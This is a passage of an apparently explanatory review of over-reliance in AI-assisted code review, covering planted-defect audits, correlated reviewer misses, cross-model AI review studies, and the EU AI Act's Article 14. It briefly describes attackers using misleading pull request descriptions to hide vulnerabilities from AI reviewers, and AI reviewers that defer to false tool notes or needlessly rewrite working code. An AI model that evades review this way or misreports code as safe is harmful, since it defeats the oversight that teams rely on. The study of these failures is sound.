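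Teaching people about errors in advance has produced mixed results. In Skitka's flight simulator, explaining errors of omission and commission to participants reduced only errors of commission. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still followed flawed advice from ChatGPT, although it is unclear how they would have done without the course. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in general, not of AI advice, in which forcing doctors to think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

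People might learn more from seeing an AI fail. In the maze studies, participants first practised with an AI that was wrong about one maze in five, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Many still accepted wrong exits later, particularly when the maze was large and they had no explanation. The practice may have reduced over-reliance, but there was no group without it for comparison. Vasconcelos and colleagues included the practice because people in early trials behaved erratically until they were familiar with the AI.

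Training could also correct people's view of their own ability. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) tested seven ways of making novice programmers engage with AI-written code, first with 82 people, and then tested the two most promising with 42. One of these, Lead-and-Reveal, gave the novices a more accurate idea of how well they could write similar code without AI, and it did not add to their mental workload. A novice who knows they could not have written a function has a reason to test it or ask for help. However, the study measured learning and self-assessment, so it does not show whether these novices would accept faulty code less often.

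## Organisational safeguards

An organisation can avoid depending on each person's vigilance by measuring how much its reviewers miss, adding another reviewer, deciding which changes need one, or automating review entirely. Researchers have tested AI reviewers much more than rules for teams of people, so a good deal of the advice on human review is still untested.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

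Airports already use something like the sentinel tasks that Yin and colleagues propose. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows that the threat was artificial, and supervisors get a record of how many artificial threats each screener caught.

This should help, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Later work by the same group found that much of this difference came from how willing people were to report a target, so making targets more common also brings more false alarms. It is also hard to tell from scores on projected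 threats whether screeners have become better at finding real weapons. The scores measure how often screeners catch pictures from the system's library, and nobody knows how many real weapons get through.

There is less evidence for work with AI. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers. Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands involved real people and showed that planted errors can measure over-reliance, but it did not test whether people check more carefully once they know some errors are planted.

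Planting defects for reviewers to find could be worthwhile for the measurement alone, since few organisations count the errors that reach production. Suppose a team's reviewers catch 70% of planted defects and also find 21 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 30 natural defects, and reviewers missed about nine. If reviewers catch only half of the natural defects, there were 42, and they missed 21. The estimate therefore depends on planted defects being about as hard to find as natural ones.

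Realistic faults are hard to make. A team that alters the AI's output instead of reusing its real mistakes must make the answer wrong enough that a careful reader would object, but not so wrong that anyone would notice at a glance. The fault can be easy to fix, as long as finding it takes the usual amount of checking. The type of fault also matters. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in AI-written financial briefs for an AI reviewer to find. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. A team that planted mostly duplicates would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

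Code also needs a safe way to remove planted faults. A planted X-ray image disappears when the screener responds, but a developer can copy a faulty branch or build on it within minutes. The team could plant defects only in a separate copy of the project that nobody can merge, but reviewers might recognise the copy. If the team plants them in the ordinary review queue, an automatic block has to stop the faulty change from being merged even if the reviewer approves it, and someone has to confirm that the fault is gone before the real change is merged.

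Reviewers should also agree to the arrangement beforehand. In 2021 the maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately faulty patches without asking, to see whether they would notice. Employees can consent to the scheme without knowing which changes are planted. Yin and colleagues call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy in systems like theirs. Individual scores are also a poor basis for a bonus or a reprimand because they are very imprecise. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted defects, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

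### Why a second reviewer should be independent

A more familiar safeguard is to have two people check each change. If each misses 20% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 20% and the second review adds nothing. When both miss a share m, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that escapes both is

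m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m = 20% and r = 0.5, 12% of defects escape, three times as many as under independence.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when they work separately, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. Suppose two reviewers who never confer each find every defect in the easier half and miss 40% of those in the harder half. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss 8% of the defects, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

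Reviewers who share information are more likely to miss the same errors. Two people who start from the same AI comments may both skip the parts of the code the comments don't mention, and two people who consult the same outdated document will both think the code is right. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. A team can reduce this overlap by having one reviewer read the code before seeing anyone's comments, or by asking one reviewer to check the code and the other to check the requirements. Both measures are sensible inferences, but no controlled trial with AI-assisted teams supports either.

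### One model reviewing another's code

Using a different AI model as the second reviewer seems to be an easy way to make the second review more independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, the two models found 85 errors (57%), while two sessions of Claude together found 43%.

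The two models' misses overlapped considerably. If they had been independent, the pair would have missed about 54 errors, but it missed 65, a correlation of about 0.3. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from using a *different* model. Of the 145 errors that allowed a comparison, two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been better at reviewing this material. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

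Song's scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because a program matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The results also depended on which sessions Song paired. Mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30% to 43%.

A reviewer that rewrites code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a revised version.

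| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's drafts came from having a second pass at all, whichever model did it. GPT-5.5's own review produced a net gain of 15 correct programs, and Claude's review produced a net gain of 21. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got significantly worse when GPT-5.5 did. No combination beat Claude working alone, so a team that could choose either model would have done best to use Claude's first draft without a review.

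The pattern follows from how many drafts were correct before review. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 faulty drafts and broke 6 of its 83 working ones. At those rates, its review would break more drafts than it fixed if more than about 90% were already correct, because there would be too few faulty ones. The recruiters who overruled an accurate AI also had too few errors to correct.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene. Their instructions did not ask for this as a separate step, which probably encouraged needless rewriting. In at least one case, the reviewer "fixed" a draft just by removing formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading it, so some of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts may have contained sound code. In ordinary work, the author could also reject bad rewrites, and the project's tests would catch some of them.

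### Missed bugs and false alarms

Current AI reviewers rarely pass a faulty program when the task is small and the requirement is clear. The November 2026 paper *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated an earlier study by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged 1,036 short Python and Java programs against written requirements and accepted about 1% of the faulty ones.

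How often they rejected correct programs depended heavily on what counted as correct:

| Programs and labels | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels after an audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

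The last two rows also include Java programs. The original labels were poor partly because the test code for one collection of problems never ran its own checks, so every program that loaded passed. Later checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. In 29 of 39 such cases from one round of checks, an AI reviewer had already named the defect, but the scoring had counted its rejection as a mistake. A company that grades an AI reviewer against the company's past approvals could make the same error and penalise the AI for finding defects that its human reviewers had missed. However, the later checks concentrated on programs that a model had rejected, so the lowest figures may be slightly too favourable to the AI.

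Even a low rate of false alarms is troublesome when bugs are rare. Suppose one change in 100 is faulty, and the reviewer catches it but also rejects 5.9% of the correct changes. About six of every seven rejections would then be false alarms. Developers would have good reason to start dismissing rejections, and might dismiss the correct one too.

The suggested fixes also need testing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports that when the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests and 85% passed the strictest tests. When they rejected a program that still looked correct after all the checks, 29% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run.

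In a separate trial, OpenAI's Codex agent could run code while reviewing programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but still rejected 18% of the 143 that the audit had labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version. Running the rewrite can show that it works, but not that the submitted program was wrong.

The 1% miss rate should not be applied to real pull requests. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested on past open-source changes missed more than a quarter of the known bugs. Those changes were larger, and part of the difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do.

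### AI reviewers over-rely on other tools

An AI reviewer can itself defer too readily to another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

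False reassurance did much more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false reassurance reduced the share of real flaws found by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a follow-up. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. The DeepSeek model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but as few as 28% of the false reassurances. Models seem to respond to an alarm by examining the relevant line, where they find the check, and to a reassurance by looking elsewhere.

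When the DeepSeek model only had to compare each note with the code, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao therefore tried checking the notes in a separate step and showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised the model's accuracy under false reassurance from 54% to 66%. A second model, from another company, improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance.

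Rewording the instructions was less dependable. Presenting each reassurance as a claim to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in a new set, where the gain was not significant. A result like the first one could easily mislead a team that tunes its review prompt on a few dozen examples.

This deference also makes reviews less independent, so several reviews give less protection than their number suggests. Suppose a scanner wrongly reports that a value is safe, an AI reviewer repeats the claim, and a person approves the change because both tools agree. The team has a record of three checks, but the second and third may only have repeated the scanner's mistake.

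AI reviewers also adjust their checking to the error rate they are told. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each one in the original filings. Claude was told that each lookup would take three minutes and that an error that got past review would lose ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

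The true error rate in the main comparison was 30%. When the reviewer model was given this figure, it let no wrong numbers through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number. Its decision was sensible given the false figure, like that of the worker in the economic models who overestimates the AI. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing. A company should be careful about putting a supplier's claimed error rate into its reviewer's instructions.

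### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that most human review should stop. AI agents can look for defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team, at lower cost and without a queue. Human reviewers are unlikely to find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible AI-written code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Requiring their approval delays the work and gives false assurance. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

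Evidence on tired and overloaded reviewers supports the argument, but the argument's claim about cost depends on how many defects an agent misses. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious defect, human review takes half an hour per change, and a person finds a quarter of the defects that the AI missed. Reviewing 1,000 changes then takes people 500 hours. If the AI has caught 95 of the 100 defects, they find an average of 1.25 more, which works out to 400 hours per defect. If the AI has caught 72, as in the test by Yang and colleagues, they find seven more, at about 71 hours each. Whether that is too much time depends on what a defect would cost, and for a payment system it may be well worth spending.

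Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, and proposes that several independent agents, possibly based on different models, should have to agree before a change goes through. Song's results suggest that a second model would help, but that the two models would still miss many of the same faults. Requiring unanimous approval also adds false alarms. If each of two reviewers wrongly rejects 5.9% of correct changes, and their mistakes are independent, the requirement would block about 11.5% of correct changes. People have blind spots too, but in Yang's test, people and the AI each caught bugs that the other had missed. Dropping either kind of reviewer would let some of those bugs through.

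Monperrus also proposes that agents should ask a person for help when they are uncertain. This works for difficulties an agent detects, but not for blind spots, because an agent has no uncertainty to report about a fault it does not detect. Attackers can also exploit blind spots. Liu and Gao describe a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading pull request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems after the attackers had refined the wording. Monperrus accepts that hidden instructions in code are a new danger without a complete defence.

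Responsibility is harder to settle by experiment. An agent cannot answer to a customer or a court for a harmful change, so a company that removes the reviewer still has to decide who will. Monperrus argues that privacy and fairness belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, and that pull-request review was never a good place to judge them. This is a fair criticism of existing review, but someone still has to notice when the finished code departs from those requirements. A person who approves changes without time to read them is responsible in name only, and their approval gives no more protection than an agent's.

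Monperrus argues that design documents and separate architecture reviews protect a system's structure better than comments on individual changes, and that agents can write explanations of the code for anyone who needs them. Teams would still lose some of the informal conversation through which people learn, and Monperrus suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. Bainbridge's plant operators are a reason to take this loss seriously, because the people who remain would likewise handle the rarest and most difficult cases with less everyday practice in reading the system.

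The case for replacing people is strongest where good tests cover a routine change and a mistake is easy to reverse, and much weaker where correctness depends on something nobody has told the agent. Monperrus also makes an exception for changes of the second kind, but it may cover many changes, and often nobody knows a requirement is missing until a person reads the change.

### Rules for human review

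Organisations that keep human review often limit the size of changes, make authors responsible for AI-written code, require a senior engineer's approval or concentrate review on the riskiest work. Most support for these rules comes from experience and opinion. The survey by Newman and colleagues shows which practices reviewers find helpful, but not how many errors they prevent, and Amazon has not published results showing whether its stricter approvals worked. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border and justice databases, warns that heavy reliance on agents could leave severe security gaps unless their code is stringently reviewed, but this is also advice rather than a measured effect.

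A size limit on pull requests should make each review less tiring, but it can hide how the parts fit together. An agent can easily divide one large change into ten small ones. If the code that reads an expiry time is in one pull request and the code that stores it is in another, each may look correct to a reviewer who sees only that part. A team that sets a limit therefore needs someone to review the combined change. The team could test the limit by planting similar defects in whole and divided changes and comparing how many of the defects reviewers find in each.

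Holding people responsible for their work has some experimental support as a safeguard. In a flight simulator study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The students were doing a short task and had the correct instruments in front of them. Developers may respond in the same way if they have time to check and can see what is wrong, but a rule that makes them responsible does not give them that time or ability. The rule will also have little effect if managers praise authors for the number of changes they submit and leave reviewers to deal with the faults.

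Senior sign-off adds a more experienced and, ideally, independent reviewer. Suppose a first reviewer misses 20% of defects and a senior engineer independently misses 25%. Together they miss 5%. If the first reviewer is less careful because a senior engineer will check the work later, and so misses 40%, together they miss 10%. That is still better than the 20% missed by one careful reviewer, but twice the 5% expected with sign-off. Senior engineers may also lack time, and their experience gives only partial protection, as it did for the radiologists who received wrong suggestions from an AI.

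Reviewing by risk makes the best use of limited time if the team can tell which changes are risky. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this approach, but it relied on well-calibrated confidence scores, and AI reviewers' own ratings can be unreliable. In Song's study, reviewers from other model families rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical. They gave the same ratings to 55% of the findings that matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real defects. Risk ratings based on what the code does, such as handling payments or passwords, depend less on the AI's judgement.

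A team also needs evidence before it stops checking the changes it considers safe. Lijo gives a rule from statistics. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, a team needs about 3/q checks in a row without finding an error. For a limit of 1%, that means about 300 clean checks, each thorough enough to have found an error if there was one. The result applies only to that kind of change and that version of the AI. Continuing to check a random sample afterwards would show whether errors had become more common and would keep people in practice at reading ordinary changes.

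### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article defines as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system.

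High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit decisions, education, migration and law enforcement. AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, can also qualify. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

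Awareness alone may not achieve much, since warnings gave Skitka's students only limited protection. The right to override a system helps only if the person has the time and information to see that it is wrong. Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because two people who check a match together may make the same mistake.

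Ordinary coding assistants mostly fall outside Article 14, since writing or reviewing software is not in itself a high-risk use. A company that uses an assistant to build a recruitment system must make sure that the finished system complies, but this does not make the assistant a high-risk system. AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance are on the high-risk list, however, and a tool that ranked reviewers by how many planted defects they caught could be one of them.
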